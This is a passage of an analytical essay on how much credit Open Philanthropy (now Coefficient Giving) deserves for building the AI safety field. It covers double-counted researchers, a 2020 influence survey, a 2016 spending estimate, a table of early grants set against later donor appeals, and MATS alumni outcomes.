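Counting one person twice makes little difference to the earlier cost estimates. Splitting credit for Hendrycks equally between CHAI and the fellowship raises the fellowship's cost per added researcher from $2.3 million to $2.5 million. Across the field, though, the overlap could be large. GovAI (2025) lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers, and Coefficient Giving says the same of people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, which it funds. Manifund cites Joseph Bloom, who received $25,000 through it in 2023 and now leads the institute's work on model transparency. Someone who took a course, joined a fellowship and won a small grant before getting such a job could be counted in three sets of results.

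In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, mostly involved or interested in work on the long-term future, including AI safety, about what had influenced them. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that FHI and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the strongest influences. Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts had done more than 100 times as much as the rest, but the respondents spread the credit much more evenly. The survey could not show what would have happened without any of these influences. It also reached mainly people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already considered promising, so it provides little information about people who tried the field and left.

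### Did Open Philanthropy "jumpstart" the field?

In his 2026 letter, Berger writes that beginning in 2015 "we jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". The date is hard to defend, because Thiel, Tallinn, James Martin and thousands of smaller donors had already kept MIRI and FHI going for years without help from Open Philanthropy.

AI Impacts attributes most of the growth in the field's spending in 2015 to MIRI and to researchers at companies, and the growth in 2016 partly to FLI's grants and further hiring by companies. Open Philanthropy funded about 18% of FLI's 2015 awards. If FLI's recipients spent 37% of their money in 2016, as AI Impacts assumes, Open Philanthropy's share of that was about $440,000, or 7% of the field's spending that year. Open Philanthropy also made its first grants to MIRI and CHAI in 2016, too late to add much to that year's spending.

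Open Philanthropy has a much stronger claim to credit from 2017 onward. In February 2017, AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when FLI's awards and some of FHI's academic grants would end. Open Philanthropy's award to FHI and support for professors and students helped the field grow instead. No other donor was ready to pay for all this, so Open Philanthropy deserves most of the funders' credit for enlarging the field, though other people started it. MIRI's first donors also deserve part of the credit for Open Philanthropy's spending, since MIRI's ideas helped persuade Karnofsky to enter the field.

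Berger also recalls that the early money went mainly to training and to young research centres. This account omits the OpenAI grant, which was about a quarter of the money in Open Philanthropy's main early grants.

### The successes it names and the grants it leaves out

Coefficient Giving's October 2025 appeal to other donors lists about ten successes. Berger's March 2026 letter and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) name several more recipients. The table compares these documents with the early grants.

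| Recipient | First Open Philanthropy grant | Named in October 2025 | Named in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2016 | No | No |
| MIRI | 2016 | No | No |
| CHAI | 2016 | No | No |
| OpenAI | 2017 | No | No |
| Percy Liang | 2017 | Yes, for Cybench | No |
| Doctoral fellows | 2018 | Perhaps, among unnamed scholarships | No |
| CSET | 2019 | Yes, for its public data | No |
| MATS | 2019 | Yes | Yes, as an early bet that paid off |

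MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, is Berger's main example. He writes that Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students linked to Stanford. It began with five fellows, now takes around 100 at a time, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. That is an impressive result for a small first grant, but the percentage does not measure counterfactual impact. MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of those it chooses would probably have entered the field anyway. (Berger discloses that his wife joined its staff in December 2025.)

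A grant's absence from the 2025 list does not mean that Coefficient Giving considers it a failure. The list was meant to attract new donors, who may care little about an institute that has closed and may dislike a grant to OpenAI. Many donors would also find MIRI's call for a ban too radical, though Moskovitz gave to MIRI in early 2026. Open Philanthropy's own survey also found that FHI was one of the strongest influences on people in the field.

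A grant's absence from the list is weak evidence that it wasn't a hit. Suppose a grant had a 50% chance of being a hit, and Coefficient Giving would name 40% of its hits and none of its other grants. The grant's absence then lowers the chance that it was a hit from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. If the grant was so controversial that it had only a 10% chance of being named even if it was a hit, its absence lowers the chance that it was a hit only to about 47%.

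The lists are better evidence of what Coefficient Giving thinks it can defend in public. To persuade other donors, it points to training programmes, tests of AI models, public data and newer research groups. It does not mention OpenAI, FHI, CHAI or MIRI, which together received most of the money it committed to AI safety before 2019.
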